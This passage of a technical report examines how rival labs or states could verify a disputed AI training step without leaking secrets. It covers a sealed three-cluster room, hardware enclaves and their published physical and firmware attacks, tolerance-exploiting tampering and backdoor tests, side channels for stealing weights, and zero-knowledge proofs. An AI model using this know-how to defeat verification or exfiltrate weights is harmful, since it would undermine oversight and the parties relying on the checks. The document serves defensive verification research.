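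Adapted to a disputed training step, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The challenger sends the hashes it wants to check through a one-way fibre link. Its own end has a laser and no light sensor, while the end in the room has a sensor and no laser. The trainer monitors the fibre for any light travelling backwards.
2. The trainer supplies the plaintext behind those hashes, the matching manifest entries and the replay metadata.
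3. Splitters copy these inputs to at least three small clusters, each cut off from every outside network. The trainer trusts one, the challenger another and a third party the remaining one. The clusters have different suppliers, hardware and software.
4. Each cluster checks the plaintext against the hashes and the manifest, and then re-runs the step.
5. Each cluster applies the rule in dispute, such as a ban on certain data, and reaches a verdict. Nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts agree.
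6. The verdict leaves through equipment that the trainer controls, and splitters let both sides see what goes out.

Comparing verdicts protects the trainer from the challenger's computer. That computer holds the plaintext weights and may well contain a program for stealing them, but it can only send out a message that matches the one from the trainer's own computer. The message can be very short. If the check finds no violation, the message may repeat only the hashes that the challenger submitted, and if it finds one, the message may identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

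Two identical messages could still carry different secrets in their timing or in small variations of the light. The trainer's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any variations, and sends the result at fixed or random times. The challenger may suspect that this equipment altered the message, so another splitter returns a copy to the challenger's computer, which compares it with the original. It is less clear how that computer could report a difference, because an alarm is also a message and could carry secrets too. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel for his network taps as an open problem.

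If the trainer cannot produce data that match a challenged hash, it fails the challenge outright. A re-run that gives a different output is less conclusive, because the replay metadata may be wrong or the equipment may be faulty. Even a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory can cause a mismatch. Cankaya proposes that both sides first test the system to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree in advance how an investigation will proceed and how much more the trainer must disclose at each stage.

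If the clusters' verdicts differ, nothing leaves and an investigation begins. The trainer's own cluster can therefore block a guilty verdict by returning "compliant" whatever the evidence shows. The third cluster makes this less useful, since the trainer would have to explain why its cluster disagreed with the other two. Cankaya regards what happens next as partly a political question and leaves it out of his design. A challenger's cluster could also cause a disagreement on purpose, and each false alarm can leak one bit, so the parties would have to limit how many they tolerate.

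### Using a fast chip that nobody trusts

A computer that only compares numbers can be small enough for its makers to prove that it works correctly, but a computer that simple cannot re-run a training step of a large model in a reasonable time. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster in two. A small trusted device, the instructor, sends commands to a fast commercial accelerator, the executor, which nobody has to trust.

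Suppose the dispute is about the weights after step 500,000. The instructor sends the executor the weights from step 499,999, the batch and the code, but withholds the recorded result. The executor does the calculation and returns its answer, which the instructor compares with the recorded result. A corrupted executor that knew the recorded result could return it without doing the calculation. Since it doesn't know the result, the easiest way for it to pass is to calculate correctly.

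This precaution has a gap if the trainer corrupted the chip, because the trainer also supplies the inputs. It could hide a signal in the batch that makes the chip alter the calculation to produce the false result. Baker and colleagues discuss the wider problem of running tests on the same kind of chip as the trainer's, and suggest several checks. The challenger could have the trainer convert its code to run on hardware the challenger trusts. It could also estimate how much time and power the job should need and look for deviations, or emulate the chip in software. If the three executors come from different makers, the trainer would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

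Parts of this scheme have working precedents. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases an output only after checking the steps that produced it. The developers tested the design in simulation and built a prototype sentry on a programmable chip with only 3,543 lines of hardware code. Another prototype, SAFER PATH, runs programs across many untrusted processors under the control of a small trusted one. It is designed to use physically different processors, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. Neither project re-ran AI training.

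### What one full step costs

The usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives the cost of repeating a step. For Llama 3.1 405B, with its batch rounded to 16 million tokens, this comes to

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

Re-running the step takes a modest amount of computing. An Nvidia H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At a realistic 40% of that speed, one ordinary server with eight H100s would finish the step in about 3.4 hours.

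Memory is a bigger obstacle. The 4.9-terabyte checkpoint and the 0.8-terabyte 16-bit copy of the weights used in the multiplications total about 5.7 terabytes. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, or 11% of that. Holding everything at once would take 71 H100s, and somewhat more to leave space for gradients and activations. Alternatively, most of the data could stay in ordinary memory and on disks, with one layer loaded at a time, since a layer's 16-bit weights take up only about 6.4 gigabytes. Repeated loading would slow the re-run, but a slow verdict is usually acceptable.

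At $30,000 per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, three clusters of eight would cost $720,000 and three clusters of 71 about $6.4 million, counting only the GPUs. Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 H100s, so the two options would need 0.15% and 1.3% as many GPUs as the original run. Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept verification equipment only if it costs less than a tenth of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

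These figures assume that all three clusters use the same kind of chip as the trainer, or that the trainer's code runs equally fast on other kinds. Neither is likely if each side insists on its own suppliers. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead of emulating an AI chip at around 10,000 times. With that overhead, the 3.4-hour job would take almost four years on similar equipment. Cankaya's emulator reproduces only the order of the arithmetic and might be faster, but he did not design it for speed.

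Bisection inside the room could avoid most of the emulation. The clusters would run the whole step on fast chips and compare hashes. If the hashes differed, they would search for the first operation whose results didn't match and emulate only that one. An H100 performs one of the model's feed-forward multiplications, for a single sequence, in about 36 milliseconds. Emulating it would take only about six minutes, even if it were 10,000 times slower. The graph and the intermediate results would stay in the room, so an outside observer would learn nothing from the search except perhaps how long it took.

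### Cleaning the room afterwards

After the verdict, the challenger's computer still contains the trainer's weights. The challenger will eventually want to repair it, replace it or check it for tampering, and the trainer will not let it leave with anything in memory. A delete command isn't enough, because the computer's software may report a deletion that never happened.

Cankaya describes a test that does not require trusting the machine. The trainer fills all of the machine's memory with random data, which no program can compress, and then requests the contents of randomly chosen positions. A machine that still holds some of the weights has no room for all the random data, so it cannot return the correct contents for every position. He estimates that filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state disks several hours.

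A machine could be set up to cheat by storing the missing data elsewhere and fetching them when asked. In principle, the delay would reveal this, because reading from local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching from another server takes 1 to 2 and even a very fast disk needs about 3. In a guarded room, staff can disconnect the machine from everything else. This matters because Cankaya knows of no demonstration that anyone can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing replies over a network.

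The test is much better at protecting weights than methods. If a machine with M bytes of memory hides k bytes, the chance that n random one-byte checks all miss the gap is about

(1 − k/M)ⁿ

For eight H100s with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, 10,000 checks would miss a hidden gigabyte of weights only about once in six million tries. But they would find a hidden kilobyte, which is enough for a learning-rate schedule and a new optimizer rule, only about once in 64,000 tries. To catch something that small, the trainer would have to read back every byte and be sure that the machine has no memory the trainer doesn't know about. Flash disks make this difficult because they contain spare capacity that ordinary commands cannot reach.

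The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experimenting with memory wiping for this purpose. Cankaya describes the experiments as early-stage work in progress, so they do not yet show that the method would withstand a determined state.

Destroying the hardware is more reliable. Shredding three sets of eight H100s after every dispute would cost $720,000 in GPUs alone, which may be acceptable between governments but is probably too much for an ordinary commercial case. It would also destroy evidence, because if the clusters disagreed, the challenger might need to examine its machine for signs of tampering. A cheaper compromise is to leave the GPUs in the room for the next dispute and destroy only the disks.

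### What could leak through the walls

Computers give off radio waves, sound and heat, and their power consumption varies with the work they do. A malicious program can use any of these as a side channel to send messages. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a GPU running an AI model, even with the GPU's built-in protections on. They consider this infeasible if the readings are aggregated over longer periods.

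For an ordinary data centre, Cankaya thinks defenders should aim to keep hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second, since blocking them completely is much harder. At a thousand bits per second, stealing the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years. But in the 3.4 hours of a re-run, the same channel could carry 1.5 megabytes, enough for much of the training code. A channel a thousand times slower could still carry 1.5 kilobytes, enough for a settings file. He therefore sets a far stricter standard for the guarded room, warning that a leak of even a few bits could matter there.

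The room is much smaller than a data centre and may need only three racks of servers, so the trainer can afford thick shielding, filters on the power lines, and jammers that drown out faint signals with noise. Some of this equipment already exists to protect government secrets, although high-grade power filters are specialist products, mostly assembled and tested by hand. Cankaya also favours jammers that detect signals while transmitting noise, but no one has yet demonstrated them for this use.

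He lists how to power the room securely as an open question. The parties could consider batteries for a single re-run. An eight-H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so three servers would use about 100 kilowatt-hours in 3.4 hours, not counting cooling. That is about the capacity of a large electric car's battery. A longer or more frequent job would need a mains connection with filters.

Sealing the room makes it harder to show people outside that everything is in order. Cameras and sensors can reveal tampering, but someone has to receive their signals, which could carry stolen data. Harack and colleagues do not have a full solution for a site without network connections. They suggest that the parties might report the result by several simple methods at once, including a flag visible from far outside the building, which can carry a one-bit verdict and is hard to hack.

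People can also carry secrets out. Cankaya suggests that the trainer could require inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another. This reduces the risk of bribery but cannot eliminate it.

### Suppliers, installation and repairs

Comparing three computers is useful only if an attacker cannot corrupt them all in the same way. This condition is hard to meet for AI hardware because few companies design or manufacture leading chips, so three servers with different brand names might contain processors from the same factory. Cankaya's division between instructor and executor reduces the problem, since each side needs an independent supply of only the small instructor device. But a fault shared by all the executors would still produce matching wrong answers, and the instructor could not detect this if the trainer's record contained the same error.

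An attacker can also buy copies of the equipment and practise in private until an attack works. Cankaya replies that the attack would have to get through every layer of defence at once, and that a state trying to cheat in secret fails if it is caught even once. This argument is more convincing for a trainer that cheats than for a challenger that steals, because the challenger keeps what it stole even if it is caught.

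Both parties also need to trust the hardware installed at the site. If the challenger inspects a server alone, the trainer may suspect the challenger of adding a hidden transmitter, and if the trainer then inspects it, the challenger may suspect the trainer of changing the processor. No sequence of separate inspections can satisfy both. Harack and colleagues propose a joint facility where engineers from both sides examine the hardware together and then seal it. They note that AI chips often fail, so the same problem returns with every repair unless the parties install spare capacity and leave broken chips in place.

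The software poses a similar difficulty. Splitters send the same instructions to all three clusters, but a device must first send those instructions to the splitters, and Cankaya has not settled who should supply that device. His paper is a working draft, and he invites experts to find mistakes in it. It assumes that the system has already been installed safely.

Baker and colleagues also say that small clusters that both sides can physically secure still need to be built. Harack and colleagues think states could start building a neutral data centre immediately, but warn that its main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. A company that needed to settle a dispute this year could not use the three-computer room, and would probably look first at the protections already built into commercial chips.

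## Re-running a block of training inside a hardware enclave

The parties could replace the jointly guarded room with an enclave, which the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. The trainer's secrets would go into the enclave, a checking program would re-run part of the training there, and only a signed verdict would come out. Cloud companies already rent out machines with enclaves, so a company could try this today. But both sides would have to trust the chip makers, and someone who can open the computer's case can break the protection cheaply.

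### How an enclave works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a computer's owner could cheat someone who rents it. The owner could read the data, or run a different program and return false results. Enclaves guard against both, using secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip.

The chip encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory, using a key that no software can read. It creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. But Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the operator can still see the pattern of memory accesses. In a re-run of training, this pattern could reveal the sizes of the tensors.

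To prove which program is running, the machine hashes each layer of software before starting it, from the firmware up to the application. The chip signs these hashes, called the enclave's measurements, with a private key derived from its built-in secrets to produce an attestation report. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so anyone can check that a genuine chip signed the report. The person checking also supplies a random number for the chip to include, so the operator cannot reuse an old report. The report contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, and only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with it.

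A measurement is useful only if the checker knows which software it represents, so each side must be able to compile the public source code into exactly the same file. The Huawei centre found this very difficult. Even if the files match, parts of the chip's firmware are closed-source, and both sides have to trust the manufacturer's description of them. The trusted computing base consists of all this software and firmware, the chip itself and the manufacturer's handling of its keys.

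Intel's older system, SGX, protects a single application. Its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, which can run ordinary software. NVIDIA has extended this kind of protection to its Blackwell GPUs, which have built-in signing keys and can work in groups of up to eight over encrypted links. Before the machine receives any secrets, a verification service compares the GPU's report and the processor's measurements with known good values. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes AI chips with such support built in from those that a processor's enclave has to connect to by other means.

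### A public checker for private code

When the training code is kept secret from the challenger, attestation proves only that some unknown program ran, and that program might print "pass" whatever the result of the re-run.

The usual solution is to divide the software in two. Both sides read and compile a public checking program, which then loads the trainer's private code and data. In a training dispute, this could work as follows:

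1. The two sides agree on the checker's source code and calculate the measurements it should produce.
2. The challenger names the part of the training to test and sends a random number. The enclave returns an attestation report, which both sides examine.
3. The trainer encrypts its weights, batches, code, settings and salts with the enclave's public key and sends them in.
4. The checker compares their hashes with the commitments that the trainer made during training.
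5. It runs the private code with no access to the network and compares the result with the trainer's record.
6. It signs "pass" or "fail", together with the commitments and the random number, and deletes everything.

The measurements have to cover everything that could affect the verdict. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclave design and identified unmeasured settings as a major source of vulnerabilities. If the checker read its error tolerance from an unmeasured file, the trainer could set the tolerance so high that any result would pass.

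A successful re-run shows only that the committed code produced the recorded output from the committed inputs, so code that copies hidden weights out of the data would still pass.

Trask and colleagues suggest that the owner show most of the code and black out the sensitive parts. They point out that any program breaks down into smaller and smaller functions, until what remains, such as adding two tensors, is no longer secret. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

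This protects well against leaks but less well against fraud, because any useful list of operations would include addition, which a program can use to replace the weights with numbers stored in the data. To prevent this, the public checker could update the weights itself and accept nothing but gradients from the private code. But the trainer's optimizer would then have to be public too.

### How AFTune divides the work

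A large model's training state does not fit in most enclaves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes AFTune, a system for clients who pay to fine-tune a provider's secret model. AFTune avoids this limit by checking small blocks of the training. The provider trains at full speed on ordinary GPUs and records hashes as it goes. Afterwards, the client picks blocks at random, and an enclave in one of the provider's processors recomputes them.

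A block might cover four consecutive layers over eight consecutive training steps. For each step, the provider hashes the activations and gradients that cross the block's edges. It also hashes the weights and the optimizer's state at the beginning and end of the block. Everything in between can be recomputed from the values that were hashed.

To check a block, the enclave loads its starting weights and optimizer state and confirms their hashes. For each step, it takes the activations from the layer below and the gradients from the layer above, repeats the calculation, and compares the results with the provider's records. Checking neighbouring blocks can show that the block's inputs were correct, which this check alone does not. The chain of checks ends at the client's own data and at a hash of the original model, which the provider published before the contract began.

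The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, when trained on 2,048 examples. The enclave had 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Size of block | Training time | Added time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recording | 115 s | – | – | – |
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 147 s | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 135 s | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
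| 4 layers, 16 steps | 128 s | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| All layers, 1 step | 188 s | 64% | 553 GB | Did not fit |

Hashing accounts for most of the added time. Before a check, the provider may also need up to 40 seconds to rebuild the block's starting state from the last saved checkpoint.

Checking the whole run would be slow. With batches of 16 examples, the run has 128 steps. If each block covers eight steps and four of the model's 40 main layers, there are 160 blocks. One enclave would need almost three and a half hours to check them all, while the training itself takes a little over two minutes. Several enclaves could share the work, but most clients would probably check only a sample. Sampling is much more likely to catch a provider that skipped many steps than one that altered a few layers once.

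These figures may be too low for other kinds of training because they come from a simple optimizer that keeps no running averages. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, switching to AdamW raised the added training time from 21% to 33% and the time to check a block from 48 to 83 seconds. AFTune hides only the weights, since the client supplies the data and settings. A system for disputes between rivals would also have to hide the data and code, using a public checker and the trainer's commitments instead of the client's hashes.

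Storage would be a serious problem in pretraining. In one step of Llama 3.1 405B, with 16.8 million tokens in the batch, the activations that pass from one layer to the next take up

16.8 × 10⁶ tokens × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 550 gigabytes

and the gradients that come back take up as much again. Over a million steps, storing them for a single edge would take more than an exabyte (a million terabytes). The trainer would have to keep only the hashes and rebuild the tensors when someone challenged a block. It could do this only if its own cluster could reproduce the step bit for bit.

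### What the tolerance could hide

The enclave runs on an ordinary processor, which rounds differently from the GPUs that did the training, so AFTune accepts a result that is close to the recorded one. Much AI training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. Rounding errors accumulate more in larger blocks, and the tolerance has to be wide enough for the largest rounding error that an honest run could produce.

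A cheating trainer could try to hide small changes within that tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports tests of two such attacks. In one, the attacker planted a backdoor or a wrong answer by slightly changing all the weights. Even the smallest change that worked was orders of magnitude larger than normal rounding error, so the check would have detected it.

The check was much less reliable against the other attack, which altered the activations while the model was answering a request. The smallest change that altered the model's answer was often about the size of the normal error in bfloat16, so no threshold could catch it without also failing honest providers. Using 32-bit numbers made the normal error 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and solved the problem. According to the paper, a provider answering a live request would rarely have time to calculate such a change. A trainer would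 have weeks or months, but the paper does not test whether altered activations could steer training.

Small changes can also add up. Each check starts from the recorded weights, so any deviation that one check accepts is treated as correct by the next. A run of a million steps in blocks of eight has 125,000 blocks, and the weights could in principle drift by the full tolerance in each one. Later training would probably undo some of the drift, but no single check would detect what had accumulated.

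*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that limits this drift. It classes each result as a normal match, an ambiguous one or a clear failure. It also adds up the small deviations in the steps it samples and limits their total, which gives a probabilistic limit on the drift over the whole run. The trainer could avoid the tolerance by using RepOps from the start.

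### Enclaves with GPUs

Repeating the step on the same type of GPU would avoid most of the rounding differences. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential mode slows the chips by running the same jobs on one eight-GPU machine with the mode on and off. A training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds with it on and 13.95 seconds with it off, a slowdown of 13%. The slowdown was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size and 24% for the first model with 8-bit numbers.

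Encrypting the traffic between GPUs caused the entire delay, and the calculations ran at normal speed. Generating text was 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software but 30% to 40% slower with unsuitable settings. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in the subject. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection works.

Eight of these GPUs have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. Training Llama 3.1 405B needs 5.7 terabytes, but a block of about 25 of its 126 layers would fit. At the speed measured for the 41-billion-parameter model, checking one training step for such a block would take about half an hour. Using several machines as one enclave would be harder, because confidential mode prevents network cards from exchanging data directly with GPU memory.

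An exact replay might still fail. Confidential mode blocks a hardware feature that some routines use to combine results from several GPUs. It also makes certain timers unreliable, which software uses to choose the fastest routine. A step first run in normal mode could therefore use different routines in the enclave and produce different bits. The trainer would have to record which routines it used and avoid those that confidential mode blocks. Asad and Grunseid did not check whether results matched between the two modes.

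Older GPUs such as the A100 have no enclave support, so Ge and colleagues pair them with an enclave in the computer's main processor. They designed the system for differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the model. A company might secretly leave out the noise to get a better model. The enclave keeps the official copy of the weights, generates the noise and makes each update, while the GPUs compute the gradients. The enclave also recomputes randomly chosen steps to check the GPUs' work.

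On language models, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on GPUs. Training entirely inside the processor's enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The weights and data are unencrypted on the GPUs, so the method suits only the trainer's own machines. The enclave also has to be in place during the original run, so the method cannot settle a dispute about a run that has already finished.

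### Google DeepMind's pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the most advanced use so far of enclaves between organisations that keep secrets from each other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested one of Google DeepMind's models without seeing its weights, and Google could not see their questions. The pilot tested a finished model and did not re-run any training.

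The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unused questions from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that the organisation's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only the old, public model GPT-2 and part of a public biology data set. The 2026 pilot was therefore the first in which both sides put confidential material at risk.

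It also shows how hard the problem of private code is in practice. Google did not have time to rewrite its software to use only open-source functions, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or confirm that it called only permitted functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system's files exactly. Google owned the model, wrote part of the code that evaluators could not inspect and ran the data centre, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. This reliance on Google may be acceptable when the main worry is that test questions will accidentally end up in training data, but in a training dispute Google would be the party under suspicion.

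The security firm CENSUS examined the same type of Google machine and reports in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but that some security weaknesses needed attention. Trask and colleagues say that computing speed is no longer the main obstacle to such tests, and that legal agreements and code review now take more effort.

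### How attackers have broken enclaves

Four recent attacks have defeated Intel and AMD enclaves. Three require physical access to the server, because the attacker must connect a device to the wiring between the processor and its memory. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, put the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. The fourth, described by Shen and Qin (2026) in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, uses only software.

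| Attack | Access needed | Cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical, on servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Secrecy and attestation |
| Battering RAM | Physical, on servers with DDR4 memory | Low | Secrecy and attestation |
| WireTap | Physical, on Intel SGX servers | Probably under $1,000 | Secrecy and attestation |
| AMD root secret | Control of the server's software and firmware | An ordinary server | Attestation, and secrecy as a result |

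WireTap extracted attestation keys from SGX, and TEE.fail extracted a key that Intel's TDX uses to certify attestation reports. TEE.fail also made it possible again to learn secrets on AMD machines by watching encrypted data change, despite a newer defence against this. Battering RAM gave attackers access to memory that the enclave was meant to protect. Anyone who can write to that memory can change a program after the chip has measured it, so the attestation report may describe software that is no longer running.

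Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD designed these chips to remain trustworthy after a security flaw by giving each firmware version its own signing key. Someone who steals an old version's key cannot calculate a newer one. But all these keys come from a single root secret, which Shen and Qin extracted. An attacker with this secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version, including one that fixes every known flaw.

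These attacks also affect GPU enclaves, because a GPU's report doesn't show which program on the main processor is controlling it. A verifier who receives a genuine GPU report and a forged processor report could wrongly believe the public checker is running.

### Why it matters who owns the machine

A trainer that owns the machine already knows the secrets inside, but it could gain a great deal by forging an attestation report. With a stolen signing key, it could report that the agreed checker ran and returned "pass" when the checker never ran, and the challenger would see a valid signature from a genuine chip. The trainer could even buy a similar server, extract its key in private and use it to sign reports about any other machine. The challenger can make this harder by registering the permitted chips in advance and rejecting reports from all others.

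If the challenger owns the machine, the main danger is theft. The challenger could read the weights, data and code from memory as the checker uses them. It could also use a stolen key to imitate an enclave, and the trainer would then encrypt its secrets with a key that the challenger controls. Before a dispute, the trainer would have no reliable way to tell the imitation from a real enclave.

The trainer would therefore usually be safer hosting the enclave itself, as AFTune's provider does. The challenger then takes the risk, because it has to accept a verdict computed on its opponent's machine.

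### Possible defences

Rezabek and colleagues note that both Intel and AMD exclude tampering with a running machine's hardware from what their enclaves promise to prevent. The chip makers designed the enclaves mainly for cloud customers who fear hostile software or a curious administrator, and expected the data centre to keep intruders away from the servers. AMD answered Shen and Qin differently, saying that their extraction of the root secret required no action because it depended on another attack that exploited a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This does not help a challenger who has to rely on a report from a Milan server. The challenger would have to reject that generation of chips altogether.

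The simplest defence against physical attacks is to guard the server. Putting the enclave in a jointly guarded room would add a second layer of protection, since a thief would have to get past the guards and break the chip. But the parties would have to build and staff the room, which they had hoped to avoid.

Rezabek and colleagues propose instead to prove that the enclave is in a particular company's data centre. Many servers contain a separate security chip, called a TPM, which signs a record of what the machine has loaded. In their system, the cloud company certifies this chip. The verifier checks that the TPM's record and the enclave's report describe the same machine, so an operator can't combine reports from different computers. They built a working version on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX, but it does not yet work with AMD's enclaves, which measure software only when the virtual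 machine starts.

The proof is useful only if the cloud company has no stake in the dispute. Rezabek and colleagues argue that such a company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible for a cloud company with no other ties to its customers. But Google trains its own models, Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. Laboratories in a dispute might struggle to find a large cloud company that both consider neutral.

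The parties could also use enclaves from several chip makers and accept a verdict only if all of them agree. This makes a false pass much harder to forge, but gives a thief more places to steal the weights from. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of three enclaves. The chance of breaking all three and forging a unanimous pass is about 1 in 8,000. But if each enclave holds a full copy of the weights, the chance of breaking at least one and stealing them is about 14%. Breaks are unlikely to be independent, since TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD.

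### Whether rival states could rely on them

Chip makers are harder to trust when the dispute is between states. Whoever controls a manufacturer's certification keys could approve a fake chip and use it to sign any report. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all based in the United States. The Chinese government would have to believe that none of them would secretly help the US government, which would have similar doubts about Chinese chips. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable.

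She is still optimistic about enclaves in the longer term. She considers today's too vulnerable for a treaty, but thinks most of the flaws can be fixed. Companies already sell private AI services that depend on enclaves, so they have a commercial reason to improve the enclaves. She finds trust in the manufacturers' keys the hardest problem. She hopes publicly available chip designs will become normal for security hardware, as open-source software has for much of the internet, and points to projects such as OpenTitan, whose designs some commercial products already use.

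Cankaya, whose guarded room avoids the need for a shared trusted processor, is more sceptical. His position seems stronger for the next few years, because inspectors still cannot confirm that a leading chip matches its published design. Gloria Z also acknowledges that manufacturing and supply chains remain difficult to verify.

An enclave is easier to use between two companies in the same country, because they may both trust Intel and Nvidia, and a court can punish anyone it catches tampering with a server. They could use one now if they agreed on who should host it and how much of the private code to show. A challenger that trusts no chip maker would need evidence it could check without relying on the machine that produced it.

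## Proving the disputed step without opening it

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer show that the result of a disputed step fits the commitments it published during training, while keeping the weights, data and replay metadata to itself. The trainer re-runs the step on its own machines and then computes the proof, which anyone can check on an ordinary computer. The challenger does not have to trust a chip maker or an expert.

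The trainer proves a public statement using private data called the witness. The statement might be that one training step turns the weights behind one published hash into the weights behind the next. The witness would then be the weights, the optimizer's averages and the batch. An honest trainer can always produce a proof that passes, and a trainer whose statement is false has almost no chance of doing so. The proof is zero-knowledge if a program without access to the witness could produce messages that no practical test can tell from the real ones. Nobody can then learn anything useful about the witness from the real messages.

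In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn that people in the blockchain industry often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean only that a proof is short. A short proof saves the challenger time but may still expose part of the witness, so a trainer should check whether a tool's proofs are actually zero-knowledge.

### How a proof checks a multiplication

Many of these systems rely on a method called sumcheck. Suppose the trainer claims that Y = XW, where each entry of Y adds up 16,384 products. The proof system treats each matrix as a polynomial, which also has values between the matrix's rows and columns. The challenger picks a random point (u, v), and the claim becomes

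Y(u, v) = Σ X(u, k) · W(k, v)

where k runs over 16,384 positions, or 14 binary digits. In each round, the trainer sends a short polynomial that describes the sum as a function of one digit. The challenger checks it against the previous round and replaces the digit with a random number. After 14 rounds, only one value of X and one of W remain to be checked. The trainer proves these from a polynomial commitment, which fixes the whole matrix but allows a proof about a single point.

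A false claim survives each round with probability at most 2/p, where p is the size of the number system. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a p of about 2²⁵⁴, so the risk is negligible. They note that the original sumcheck is not zero-knowledge, because the trainer's messages contain values of the secret polynomials. Their system hides these values inside commitments.

Functions such as softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into proportions, don't reduce to sums and products, so the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Liao and colleagues use tables of 65,536 entries and split each softmax input into five pieces to fit them. In the tests in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time across four models.

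### How much bisection saves

The computing time needed for a proof depends on its number of constraints, the equations that the witness has to satisfy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition in a GPU's own arithmetic takes about 90 constraints, and that one GPU can prove about a million constraints a second. The table applies these estimates to Llama 3.1 405B.

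| What remains in dispute | Constraints | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| A whole training step | 1.8 × 10²¹ | Over 50 million years |
| One feed-forward multiplication, for one sequence | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 20 years |
| One entry of its output | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| One multiplication and addition | 90 | Under a millisecond |

If the parties can narrow the dispute to one entry, a proof takes little computation even at these rates. Checking the commitments may then take more than the arithmetic. The entry depends on 16,384 activations and 16,384 weights, or 64 kilobytes in 16-bit numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 7,500 constraints for each 64-byte block of SHA-256, so hashing these inputs would take 7.7 million constraints, five times as many as the arithmetic. They prefer Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, for the trainer's commitments, but the trainer has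 to choose the hash function before training begins.

A rival laboratory that lacks the inputs for bisection would have to use a proof of randomly sampled entries, which takes more computation and can miss small changes.

### What existing systems have proved

Early proofs of complete training steps covered small networks. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved one update of an eight-layer network with ten million parameters in less than a second. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a later system, needed 882 seconds per update for an image classifier of about the same size. Kaizen also combines the proofs of successive updates into one short proof.

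The zkLLM system has handled models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it proves only a forward pass, so it shows only that a committed model gave a certain answer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give its proving time as just under 15 minutes. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls zkLLM a milestone and credits its special methods for attention and table lookups.

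Liao and colleagues came closest to proving a disputed step of a large model. Their system, later renamed VeriLoRA, proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for LoRA fine-tuning.

| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One update, batch of 64 | 10 million | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen | One update | 10 million | 882 s |
| zkLLM | One forward pass | 13 billion | Under 15 min |
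| VeriLoRA | One LoRA update, batch of one | 13 billion | 249 s |

The last figure leaves out 554 seconds for the commitments, so one step on one example took about 13 minutes on an A100. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. LoRA also avoids much of the work of ordinary training because it freezes the original weights. A pretraining step computes a gradient for every large matrix and updates the matrix, and the proof would have to cover all of this.

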